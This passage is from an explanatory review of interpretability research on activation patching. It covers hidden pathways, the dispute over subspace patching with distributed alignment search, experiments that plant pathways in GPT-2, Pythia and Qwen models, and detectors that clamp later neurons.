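which is about 41% farther out than any natural activation. Each number is normal by itself, and only the combination is new. Grant and his colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. Among shapes without dents or holes, only a box lined up with the axes is immune to it.

They also measured how far three common methods push the activations of real language models:

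- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation down into a few learned features and rebuilds it from them. The language model then runs on the rebuilt version.
- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a direction in a layer, which is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. It trains the weights so that swapping the value of this sum between two inputs changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts.

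The researchers tested the first two methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and DAS on an older model with 7 billion. They compared altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than one set of natural activations was from another. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless.

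### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if later computation ignores it. For instance, if the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, changing them from 3 and 1 to 9 and −5 makes no difference, even if no ordinary input produces 9 and −5. In general, if *W* is the next layer's weights, *h* the activation and *v* the divergence, then *v* is harmless to that layer's output when *Wv* = 0:

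*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* + *Wv* = *Wh*

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which mean-difference patching activates such a pathway. The network assigns an input to class A if the outputs of three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two natural inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
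|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, plus the mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, plus the mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer to A on both B inputs, but on the first, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is silent on every natural input. A researcher who saw only the answers would count both as successes.

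Whether this violates subtractivity depends on whether the normal system is defined by its wiring or by its function. The patch changes no weights, so it adds nothing to the wiring, as with self-repair. But unit 3 normally plays no part in recognising class A, so activating it adds a component to the functional architecture for that task. The network then recognises class A by a route that the normal network does not use, and the usual inference from a damaged system's working parts to the normal system would be wrong.

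The harm also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Someone who only wants to control the network's answers may not care which route the patch uses, but a hidden pathway can still cause problems later. In an extended version of the network, the network still classifies the first patched B input as A in some contexts, but in others it switches to a third class, C, which those contexts would not produce by themselves. A researcher who tested only the first kind of context would miss the switch to C.

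### The dispute over subspace patching

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a hidden pathway that arises when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input *x*, the units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and

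output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. The patch shifts both units by the same amount so that their sum matches the sum for the other input.

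| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, as if the researcher had patched unit 3. The difference in unit 1 sets the size of the shift, and unit 2 carries the shift to the output. Patching either unit alone would not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. In the two-name task, heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about which name came first, and the name movers use it to choose a name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups, but earlier work had found it contributes little. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries the name order, both in this MLP and in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders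 and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. A figure above 100% means the wrong name now had the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that the three name movers can't use to direct their attention.)

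In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP makes the right answer slightly more likely. There was a direction with a stronger effect even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, which contain no learned information about names.

They expect such directions to be common. This MLP expands its input into 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of the directions in the larger space are disconnected. Information that passes along the residual stream also shows up in those directions. There is nearly always another direction that can write what later components respond to. An MLP between two communicating components therefore probably contains both kinds of direction, whatever its own function.

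The MLP may instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and the patch may change only one of them. Makelov and his colleagues cannot rule this out for any particular MLP, but they consider it unlikely in general, since nearly every MLP on such a route would need two signals that cancel almost exactly.

They found a stronger version of the effect in GPT-2 XL, where patching a direction in an MLP could change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. They also showed that a well-known method for editing facts changes an MLP's output in much the same way, which may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

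In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had helped develop. They agreed that such directions are common, but regarded them as part of how networks represent information rather than as illusions.

One of their objections is that the test for an illusion also rejects unit 3 in the toy network, although that unit obviously carries the signal. Raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of unit 3's direction counts as disconnected. They calculate that without that part, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

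This calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than the original. Makelov's code rescales it to full length. Wu and colleagues expected this to strengthen their objection, but with rescaling the output returns to 5 and unit 3 passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because the same steps make it identical to what remains of unit 3's direction. So the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and his colleagues had already admitted that the distinction is artificial there, since a different choice of coordinates reverses the roles.

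The objection about GPT-2 is more persuasive. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and his co-authors call this a failure to find anything, and say they saw about 85% when they applied DAS to another model. They add that a large percentage change in the logit difference can be trivial. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, about half of the logit difference is gone, but the model gives the same answer. In their original paper, however, Makelov and his colleagues argued that an effect of this size still matters, because several components often share a signal, and three of this strength together would change the answer.

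Wu and his co-authors also criticise the experiment on facts because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert one particular answer.

When they repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they got similar success rates, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Neither side thinks this MLP carries the order of the names, but they disagree about whether the patch would mislead a careful researcher. A researcher who insists on a high success rate would have rejected the direction in the MLP. That standard doesn't help, however, if a hidden pathway is strong enough to change the answer by itself.

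### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which patches succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). In one of their two tasks, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

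Each planted unit computes

ReLU(*s* − *b*)

where *s* is a weighted sum of the inputs to an MLP somewhere after the patch. The threshold *b* is slightly higher than the largest value of *s* on any prompt in the benchmark, so the unit is silent on all of them. Suppose *s* never exceeds 5 on those prompts, its standard deviation is 1, and *b* is 5.5. If a patch pushes *s* to 6.5, the unit outputs 1, which Liu and Chen calibrated to change the logit difference by about 3.

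They planted 24 units at a time. Half responded to directions in which activity normally varies a lot, so a patch could activate them simply by going too far in a familiar direction. The other half responded to directions in which activity hardly varies. There were four kinds of pathway:

- Silent: new units that act directly on the answer.
- Hijack: extra input to one existing neuron.
- Distributed: extra input spread over 64 existing neurons.
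- In-range: extra input spread over 128 existing neurons, with a limit that keeps each one within its natural range.

Liu and Chen carried out 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including ordinary patches, mean-difference patches of various strengths, and directions from DAS. They counted a patch as successful if the model gave the other prompt's answer. They then repeated each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If a successful patch no longer produced the new answer, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. For example, if the logit difference in favour of the new answer is 3 with the pathways on and −1 with them off, the success depended on the pathways.

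### Why distance is a poor warning

One obvious precaution is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones and distrust those that are far away. Liu and Chen tested whether such distances can identify the wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

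On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Across both tasks, neither this distance nor a measure based on the local shape of the natural activations scored above 0.62. Scores well below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a large change. Two other measures scored better in some cases but were inconsistent.

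Distance did better when the test included failed patches, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding patches whose result came mostly from a planted pathway. It therefore has some use as a general warning sign, but it fails on successful patches, which are the ones researchers base their conclusions on.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patched activations that lie far from natural ones, and classifies them as harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. This rule would classify a genuine success as pernicious if it required a large change, and might not flag a planted pathway that needs only a small change.

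### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens after the patch. It first records how active each later MLP neuron is on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% at either end. Then it repeats the patched run and clamps every neuron to its recorded range. If a neuron normally stays between 0 and 2 but the patch pushes it to 7, the detector sets it to 2. It works through the layers in order, so later neurons respond to inputs that it has already corrected. The score is the amount of support for the answer that this removes:

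score = (logit difference before clamping − logit difference after clamping) / typical logit difference

For both differences, a positive value means more support for the patched model's answer, and the score is 0 if clamping does not reduce that support. Suppose the difference is 4 in the patched model, clamping changes it to −1, and the typical difference on ordinary prompts is 4. The score is then (4 − (−1)) / 4 = 1.25. Harmless divergence that does not change activity in later layers gives a score of 0.

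The table compares the detector with distance to the nearest natural activation. The silent, hijack and distributed pathways are labeled "visible" there because they can push single neurons out of range.

| Model and task | Distance, visible pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
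| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

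The detector scores high on visible pathways partly because it looks for the kind of activity that Liu and Chen planted. For the silent pathways, clamping almost repeats the operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen treat these results as a check that the method works at all, and the in-range pathways as the real test.

Clamping mostly fails that test, for the reason the circle illustrates. Both numbers in (*r*, *r*) are within their usual limits, so clamping each one separately changes nothing. The last column shows a variant meant to catch unnatural combinations. Before clamping, it moves each later layer's activity onto a flat surface fitted through the 30 most similar natural examples. This helps in both Pythia models and on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B. On pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, none of the measures tried was reliably better than guessing, so the problem remains unsolved.

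Results for single configurations can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The table averages over several configurations, but at most five for each GPT-2 figure.

### Searches that find the hidden route

DAS is especially likely to use a hidden pathway because its training rewards any direction that produces the right answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with visible pathways, those pathways supplied most of the support for the answer in 81% to 100% of its successes. On verbs, this was true of at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

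They also ran a restricted search that excluded the direction DAS finds in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activations vary most. If the genuine signal lies in those directions, any success must come from elsewhere. On pronouns, the restricted search still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of visible pathway, and most of those successes relied on planted pathways. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists.

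### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often such pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to unaltered models and counted the successful patches that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that activity outside the natural range supplied more than a typical logit difference.

This was true of at most 0.8% of successes for standard methods in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and of none in Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted searches that excluded the direction DAS normally finds and only one of the main directions produced 2,232 successes, none of which scored above 1. These searches probably found parts of the genuine signal that the restriction had not excluded.

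In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task scored above 1 when a restricted search excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 did when it excluded four, or about 30% each time. On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases occurred at the last word of the prompt, where ordinary patches produced none. The patch had driven normally active neurons too far rather than activating normally silent ones. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. The searches also rarely succeeded, with a success rate of about 6% on verbs.

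The low figures for standard methods are evidence only against hidden pathways that push single neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for visible pathways but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. If natural hidden pathways work through unusual combinations of normal activity, the test would miss nearly all of them.

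It can also miss pathways that run through attention heads or other positions, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last position. In the two largest models, it checks only every second MLP layer. Later components, including counterweights, may compensate for the clamping, which would distort the score. The evidence comes from a few simple tasks in models with no more than about 7 billion parameters.

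### Training a search to stay in range

Grant and colleagues propose keeping patched activations close to natural ones while DAS is learning its direction. They add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, which compares each patched activation with a natural target. Suppose a patch should change the country in a prompt from France to Germany but leave the language as English. The target is then the average activation for English prompts about Germany. If *p* is the patched activation and *t* the target, the penalty is

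½ × (distance between *p* and *t*)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of *p* and *t*)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. The penalty is therefore smallest when the patch produces exactly the target.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without making DAS less accurate. Grant and his colleagues also tested a version that applies only to the directions DAS identified as relevant, using a small network that sorts artificial data into ten classes. When this penalty replaced the usual training goal, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of their training. Across 30 training runs, those with greater divergence tended to be less accurate on such classes, but the runs used three different training methods, which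 may account for some of the relationship.

The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and the paper that introduced it acknowledges that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's results make this limitation more serious, because the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the ones closest to natural activations.

Liu and Chen therefore tried penalizing unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. In GPT-2, on the pronoun task with visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had mostly switched to the model's own mechanism. In restricted searches, where the main genuine directions were unavailable, the penalty made success less common, but at least 92% of the remaining successes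 still relied mainly on planted pathways.
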